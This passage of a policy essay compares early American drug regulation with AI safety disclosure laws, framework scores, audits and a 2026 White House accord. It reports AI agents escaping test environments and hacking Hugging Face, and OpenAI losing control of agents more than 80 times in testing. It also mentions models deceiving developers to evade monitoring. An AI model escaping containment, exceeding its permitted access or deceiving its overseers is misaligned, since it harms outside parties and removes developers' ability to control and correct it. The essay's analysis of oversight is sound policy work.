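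OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

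Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous. He was not neutral, because Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the accusation had not led to a public ruling. Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher in its article and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

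The Midas Project has the stronger case on procedure. OpenAI could have amended the framework first, but instead it explained its reading of the framework in a report it published with the model. The question of autonomy is harder to settle from outside because it depends partly on internal tests and expert judgements.

Some commitments leave even less for an outsider to check. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The promise is public, but outsiders would need board records or testimony to find out whether the directors keep it.

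A careful reader can still find gaps in what companies publish. In 2025 an outside researcher compared the safety claims of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the test results in their reports, and concluded that the results mostly did not support the claims. OpenAI said its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four tests the company reported. OpenAI did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying how a person would have scored.

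The same researcher found signs that companies were underestimating their models. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on one set of AI research tasks, where METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. None of this proves that the models were dangerous, and the companies may have had better evidence that they did not publish.

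The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, turns this kind of evidence into grades. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep future human-level AI under control. Newspapers can report a grade more easily than an argument about test methods. But the grade depends on how the experts weigh very different kinds of evidence, and a company can earn credit for a policy that it later ignores. The Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023, so low grades support its campaign. It publishes the evidence behind the grades, so sceptical readers can regrade the companies themselves.

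### Who pays the reporters

Adams looked for the influence of advertisers in what newspapers left out. When someone died after taking a headache powder, the local papers almost always omitted the name of the product. Some advertising contracts became void if a state passed a law hostile to patent medicines. Refusing the money was hard. The *Pittsburg Gazette* tried rejecting all patent-medicine advertisements but got no support from the public and went back to accepting them.

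AI companies now pay publishers to use their articles. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024 that the *Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The *Financial Times* and *The Atlantic* also made agreements with OpenAI that spring. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission, which gives it a financial interest opposed to OpenAI's.

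Vox has indirect ties to both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Its parent company announced a deal with OpenAI about a week after Vox published the leaked exit documents. Future Perfect, the section of Vox that broke the story, has received money from a foundation whose main donor invested early in Anthropic. Vox discloses both ties, and says that its reporting is independent and that the foundation has no editorial input. The story holds up well, because OpenAI apologised and changed its agreements. It is weaker evidence that Vox would pursue the next story as hard, now that its parent company could lose a contract with OpenAI.

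Charities also pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds journalists at established news organisations. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early investor in Anthropic. Tarbell says donors have no control over what its journalists write. A funder can still influence coverage by paying for more reporters on the risks it worries about than on other subjects.

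Adams's method could help show whether such ties have changed coverage. Someone could take a list of safety incidents and compare how often publishers with and without licensing deals reported each one, named the company and followed up. The comparison would be most informative for publishers whose coverage could be measured before and after they signed.

### From a news report to an official inquiry

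Publicity can also bring in officials who have more power than reporters. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment through a software flaw, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, but OpenAI revealed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

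Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. State attorneys general cited that article in an August letter to OpenAI. They said the company had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Fifteen states joined the demand for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

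Readers could not question Reuters's sources, but an attorney general can investigate and may be able to compel a company to produce its records. This incident also had a victim outside OpenAI, which would have made it hard to keep secret. If the agent had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, reporters would have needed the company or someone inside it to tell them.

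## Laws that require labels and disclosures

Attorneys general and reporters can do more when the law requires a company to put its claims on record. American drug law first required labels, then banned fraudulent claims, and finally required proof before sale. Most current AI law resembles the first two stages.

### How drug law moved from labels to proof

Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a medicine's label had to state the amount of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, eucaine (a local anaesthetic), chloroform, cannabis, chloral hydrate or acetanilid in the medicine. A maker could keep every other ingredient secret, even a poison, as long as the label did not misstate it. The Act did not cover newspaper advertisements, so a company could still use them to promise cures that it did not claim on the label.

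Some makers used the Food and Drugs Act to advertise their medicines. The Act protected shopkeepers from prosecution if the maker had signed a guaranty that the product was legal. Makers could file a general guaranty with the Department of Agriculture, receive a serial number and print "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on every package. Many buyers thought this meant the government was vouching for the medicine, but the department had not tested it. In 1914 the department decided to abolish the phrase and the numbers.

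Fines were small. In 1908 a jury convicted Robert Harper, who sold a headache remedy called Cuforhedake Brane-Fude, over false statements on its label. The judge fined him $700, although he had reportedly made about $2 million from the product.

Claims of cure were harder to prosecute. A Kansas City doctor named Johnson sold a "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", and the government charged that he knew it was worthless. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that even a deliberate lie about a cure did not violate the 1906 Act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read the ban on false labels as covering only a medicine's identity and perhaps its strength and purity. He noted that Congress had assigned the examination of medicines to the Bureau of Chemistry, which was better suited to judging ingredients than medical effects. He also doubted that Congress had wanted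 to settle questions on which medical opinion was sharply divided. Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied in dissent that some claims are not matters of opinion, since no honest doctor believes that a worthless substance cures cancer.

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned claims of cure on labels if they were "false and fraudulent". The Supreme Court ruled in 1916 that this required prosecutors to prove that the maker intended to deceive, as well as that the claim was false. The maker of Banbar, a plant extract sold for diabetes, won in court on this ground. The government produced death certificates for people whose testimonials he had used, but he said he had believed their letters. The intent requirement gave makers a reason not to test their products, because a maker who had never done so could more easily claim to be sincere.

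In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of this Elixir Sulfanilamide but not its toxicity, because no law required a toxicity test. The FDA recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but the rest killed 105 people, 34 of them children. The agency could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a solution, the label would have been accurate and the sale legal.

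The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a maker to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The maker could sell the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. The act also ended the requirement that the government prove fraud when a label made a false claim of cure.

Thalidomide exposed gaps in the new system. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. But its American distributor had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, which the law allowed. The 1962 amendments tightened control of such trials. They also required makers to prove by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked, and ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not object.

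Congress applied the new standard to drugs that had reached the market since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984, of 3,443 products, the FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 cases still open. About 31 per cent of the products had passed a safety check and been prescribed for years without adequate evidence that they worked as claimed. Some of these may still have helped patients, since a drug could fail the review because nobody had run a good trial. The review took nearly two decades, and the drugs that failed stayed on sale for much of that time.

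### What AI developers must disclose

Three sets of rules now require the leading AI developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. California's is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current terms come from an amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply.

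| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
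| What they must publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' role | The same, but the framework must be "in detail" | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to deal with systemic risk |
| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or the framework, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same | Fines for giving the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
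| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An operation here is a single calculation made while training the model. The European threshold is one-tenth of the American one, so the extra duties can apply to smaller training runs. The maximum fines differ even more. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for one violation in California. California and New York both started with higher maximums. Amendments to SB 53 lowered California's from $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's lawmakers lowered theirs from $10 million for a first violation and $30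 million for later ones.

The two state laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The developer decides what counts as too dangerous, but it must then follow its framework and can be fined if it does not. A system card can serve as the report on a new model, so companies that already publish good ones may have little more to do.

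Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who later obtains that version can check whether the redactions were honest.

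SB 53 also defines serious incidents narrowly. The state said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

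New York will use almost the same definitions as California but will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Its law also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator, and the office can write further rules. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts and includes no evidence about the model. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A developer could advertise its place on the list much as medicine makers advertised their serial numbers, and customers might again mistake a filing for government approval.

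In Europe, most of the detailed safety information goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that do not sign must still comply, and must show it in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models starting in August 2026.

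### What an honest mistake excuses

The exception for honest statements in SB 53 and RAISE resembles the Sherley Amendment's fraud test but is narrower. Under the 1912 amendment, a sincere belief was enough to protect a maker, even if the belief was foolish. To qualify for the newer exception, an AI developer's statement must be made in good faith and be reasonable under the circumstances. The maker of Banbar would probably have met the first condition but failed the second, because a few letters of thanks are poor evidence that a plant extract treats diabetes.

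Suppose a developer runs one short multiple-choice test, then announces that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus. Even if its staff believe the claim, a prosecutor could argue that the test was too weak to support it, without needing a private email in which someone admitted to lying. This partly fixes the worst problem with the 1912 law, which was that sellers benefited from not checking their claims.

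Judges will have to decide what is reasonable with little to guide them. A developer could defend a weak test by showing that its competitors used similar ones. Neither law specifies whether the developer must prove that its statement was reasonable or the attorney general must prove that it was not. The EU Act has no matching exception, but it allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a careful developer that makes a mistake should have a defence under it too.

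The American bans are also limited to statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about following the framework. They would usually not cover a company that made up a coding benchmark score, just as the 1906 Act did not cover false claims that a medicine cured cancer. Every frontier developer is forbidden to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

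### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

Both states make developers keep the promises in their frameworks, so the value of the laws depends heavily on what the companies promise. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

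The study scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores. The study includes the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can dispute individual scores.

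Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The scores measure written commitments against a deliberately demanding ideal, not how safe the companies are. An imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a typical company could triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

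The weakest parts were those that would let an outsider catch a company breaking its commitments. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several companies judged risk partly by comparison with their competitors, so they could lower their standards together without any of them breaking a commitment.

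xAI's framework shows how a commitment can disappear. A draft contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests, and the final framework that it published in August left the limits out. Since a draft is not binding, xAI had not broken a rule. SB 53 would now make a large developer publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give a reason, but the law does not require the reason to be a good one.

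The study has weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this, and their published reasoning makes it easier to check for favouritism, but the tie is still awkward. The ranking also depends on what an assessor chooses to count. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but another project, AI Lab Watch, had given Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 because it also looked at research and other evidence of what the companies do. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced its framework in February 2026.

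Still, the low scores matter for the new laws because a vague framework is difficult to violate. A company can be caught breaking a promise to pause training at a specified test result, but probably not a promise to "take appropriate action." Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, and a disclosure law with no minimum standard may encourage it. The 1906 Act avoided this problem for the ingredients on its list, because makers could not choose their own definitions of substances such as morphine.

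### Cases against false claims about AI

Older laws cover many of the false statements that the new ones miss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It also expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. These rules go further than the Sherley Amendment but not as far as the 1938 Act, because the advertiser does not have to show its evidence to anyone until the FTC asks.

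Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found it was 53 per cent accurate on general text, where a coin toss would average 50. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model mainly to judge academic writing and then sold it for other kinds of text. Workado settled, and the FTC's order became final in August 2025. The company must have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim and had to notify its customers, but it paid no fine.

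The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, has brought similar cases over claims made to investors. Delphia, an investment adviser, said that its AI used clients' own data to predict which companies would succeed. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data this way, but it kept making similar claims. It settled in March 2024 for $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC relied partly on a rule that prohibits misleading clients, whether carelessly or deliberately.

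The FTC could compare one accuracy figure with another, and the SEC could ask Delphia whether a product feature existed, so neither regulator needed to understand the most advanced AI. A claim that a model is safe is much harder to disprove. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews.

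California is now testing whether older law applies to a frontier developer's safety claims. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents were already escaping in the weeks before the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents.

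Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also said that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on any of this. Whatever the result, the case matters for outside checking because OpenAI may have to produce internal records that would show whether its assurances were true. California's unfair-competition law does not require proof of intent, so Bonta would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI lied.

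### Would a regulator like the FDA work for AI?

In 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes him and other supporters of the idea, as well as its critics. The institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, takes no position on whether to create a new agency.

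The FDA's greatest power is that a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. A large technology company can treat a fine as a business expense, as Harper could have done with his $700 fine, but it cannot do the same with being kept off the market. AI Now regards approval before sale as potentially the most powerful stage at which to regulate. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still order studies or press for a recall, but it has been much less successful.

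Approval requirements also produce knowledge. Drug companies ran proper trials because they could not sell drugs without them, and AI Now argues that much of what people know about how drugs work came from this requirement. The review of older drugs supports the argument, since doctors had prescribed more than a thousand products whose makers lacked good evidence for them. AI Now would also like AI developers to prove their products' benefits, because a regulator cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits.

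It is hard to decide what an AI developer should have to prove. A drug has a fixed composition, and its maker seeks approval for particular diseases. A general-purpose model might draft a contract or write code for a cyberattack, and nobody can list all the ways it might do harm before it goes on sale. AI Now therefore thinks FDA methods fit particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A hospital can test whether a program finds tumours in X-rays, for example, and the FDA already approves AI medical devices. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests that rules for preventing financial crises may be a better guide.

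Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Drug regulation offers some evidence for this worry. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs without improving their average quality, though others replied that the decline had started before the law. Delay could do more harm in AI, where a model may be out of date within months. An expensive approval process could also protect the largest developers from smaller rivals, which AI Now also considers a danger.

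In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's more cautious approach. They argue that governments that act too early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed, so SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that can guide later laws. This is a sensible reason to start with disclosure but a weaker one to stop there, because Congress kept the 1906 labeling rules for three decades and moved to approval only after the elixir had killed 105 people. Even Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen outside evaluation and get better information about serious incidents. Illinois has already gone further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

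A narrower form of approval seems more practical than full FDA-style approval. A regulator could ask for proof about only a few specified dangers, such as whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. But a check just before sale would miss harm that a model does during development. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models that OpenAI had not released, just as thalidomide reached American patients through trials of a drug that the FDA had not approved. Congress responded in 1962 by regulating drug trials as well as sales, and an AI regulator would need similar authority over what developers do with models before release.

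## Required audits and what follows a bad finding

No American law requires a frontier developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model. California and New York require large developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played in testing, but a developer can comply by disclosing that they played none. Illinois will be the first state to require an outside check, starting in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors before then.

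### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, in July 2026. Much of it follows the California and New York laws, but the audit requirement is new. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

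Every year the developer must hire a qualified outsider to check whether it is following its own framework. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives the main terms. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and the results also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and for screening out conflicts of interest. Since the developer hires the auditor, the ban on a financial interest presumably does not cover the audit fee.

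An audit of this kind would help most in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Only OpenAI had the relevant internal tests, which an auditor could have read. An audit would help much less if the framework promised little, because the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

The law's whistleblower rules may also help auditors. Large developers must keep an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, and must give officers and directors a summary of the reports every quarter. An auditor who asked for those summaries could compare them with what managers had said.

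Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A bad audit finding would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case, but it would not bring a fine by itself.

Developers may eventually be able to meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list any federal requirements that are at least roughly as strict as its own, including requirements for audits. A voluntary promise would probably not qualify, because it is not a requirement.

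### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise of that kind. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Despite its title, it covers current models, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Some accounts call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

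The accord is two pages long and asks companies to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
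3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

Listed companies use a similar structure for their financial accounts, but theirs is backed by law. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it acknowledges that laws might follow. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments morally binding, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot once they have access.

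Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) viewed the accord more favorably, as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

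The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026) listed the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
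| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The companies have agreed to hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards, which is odd because an auditor compares what a company does with a stated standard. An auditor who starts work in December may have only a roadmap to examine. The companies will also write the standards themselves, so six auditors could check against six different sets of rules.

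No date is set for finishing the audit, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met its deadline even if the auditor takes two years to report. Under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the board committee rather than the public, and customers may never learn what it contained.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and would probably gain business if developers had to use accredited assessors. The complaint is still fair, because Anthropic could name as its auditor either METR, which takes no payment from it, or Accenture, which is under contract to it and is one of its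 big customers.

Desai worries about firms auditing safety controls that they helped a developer design. A narrow contract is another risk, because customers may take a favorable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria and tell readers what they left out. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels could also show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust, but the accord sets no minimum level.

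It is hard to say who is qualified to audit an AI developer. Evaluators such as METR understand how models behave and how attackers use them. Firms such as Schellman know how to examine a company's records and check whether staff follow its procedures. Desai accepts that an audit needs both skills and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything about an AI system. In 1905, by contrast, two chemists with a sealed box of headache powder had all the expertise they needed to identify its contents.

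Some of the missing rules could come from accountants. The American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC have begun offering a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. This timetable is much firmer than the accord's, but the service is designed for companies buying AI agents and will not necessarily show whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

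### Government testing before release

The federal government also tests models itself. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. Trump expanded this arrangement with an executive order on 2 June. Newsday (2026) reported that, under the order, the government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer chooses to take part.

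Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. A month is enough to attack a model's safeguards or test it on simulated computer networks. It would not have been enough for METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, which took about eleven weeks, though METR was studying the whole company rather than a single model.

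Officials finished the detailed testing framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the document, and that companies left out of its briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework, arguing that it must be public and that officials should develop it openly. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, posted the letter on its website.

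Security may justify keeping the details of the tests secret, but not the basic terms, such as which models officials examine, who sees the results and what happens if a model does badly. If those terms are secret, a developer can announce that the government has tested its model, and outsiders can't tell how much assurance the testing provides.

### Proposals for a federal system

One proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test each model before it is released. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that the Center could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if the Center missed its deadline. The rule would therefore matter only if the Center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Developers would also have less reason to help the testers finish on time.

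The Institute also questioned the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, and a government team might examine them faster and more independently. But a government team answers to politicians. Arthur Cramp thought politics had stopped health agencies from telling the truth about large medicine companies, and a president who wants American developers to win the AI race might put similar pressure on federal testers.

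The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also includes private verification. Its first title, on governing frontier AI, has one part on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and another on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. If Congress passed a strong enough version, Illinois might accept the federal audit in place of its own. Passage does not look imminent, because Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed the accord and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

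Another proposal would create an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine them or bar them from the business. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version could hire specialists more easily than a government agency and update its rules without waiting for Congress. It could build on the accord's signatories' existing agreement to meet regularly to set standards.

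FINRA has power over brokers because federal law makes nearly every firm that deals with the public join it. An AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget, but a body with six members would depend heavily on each of them.

Any of these systems would need someone to check the auditors. Desai suggests independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. In 2002, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A similar body for AI could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, or compare the evidence in the evaluator's files with what it published. That comparison would be especially useful where a developer has redacted the public version, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. But the body would struggle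 to find independent inspectors, because many of the people who could judge an evaluator's work have worked for an evaluator or a developer.

### How findings about medicines led to action

Under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, if the Bureau of Chemistry found that a medicine broke the law, the Secretary of Agriculture gave the seller a hearing and then sent the analysis to a federal prosecutor. The prosecutor was legally required to bring the case without delay. Officials could seek a fine or seize the goods.

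In December 1912, a few months after the Sherley Amendment banned fraudulent claims of cure, the government seized several cases of a medicine called Eckman's Alterative that the maker had shipped from Chicago to Omaha. The packages included claims that it prevented pneumonia and cured tuberculosis. The Eckman Manufacturing Company argued that the charges were legally inadequate and that Congress had no power to pass the amendment, but it did not offer to prove its claims. The trial court rejected the company's arguments and condemned the bottles.

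The company appealed to the Supreme Court and lost in January 1916, in *Seven Cases v. United States*. Hughes, who had dissented when the Court held that the law did not cover the claims made for Johnson's cancer treatment, wrote the opinion. He held that Congress could act against deliberate lies about a medicine even though doctors often honestly disagree about what works.

Condemning a few cases of bottles had taken just over three years. The judgment applied only to the packages in Omaha, so officials would have had to seize any others separately. It was more widely useful as a precedent, because every maker now knew that the government could seize goods that carried fraudulent claims.

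The Post Office could do more damage to a seller who worked by mail. Under a fraud order, the local postmaster stopped delivering the company's letters, returned them to the senders marked "fraudulent" and refused to cash its money orders. The Postmaster General could issue an order without a jury, but courts could overturn it. In 1902 the Supreme Court overturned one against the American School of Magnetic Healing, a Missouri business that offered to cure people through the power of the mind. The Court considered the value of such treatment a matter of opinion. A seller could also start again under another name.

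Magazines that refused a medicine's advertisements did not have to prove anything to a judge. But each refusal bound only one publisher, so the maker could spend the same money on advertisements elsewhere.

Penalties were often small compared with the harm. The S. E. Massengill Company paid $26,100 in fines over Elixir Sulfanilamide, about $250 for each of the 105 deaths. Still, people who had read of a bad analysis could usually find out whether the federal courts had acted on it, because the 1906 Act required the government to publish a notice of the product, the charge and the result after each court judgment.

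### What developers did after bad findings

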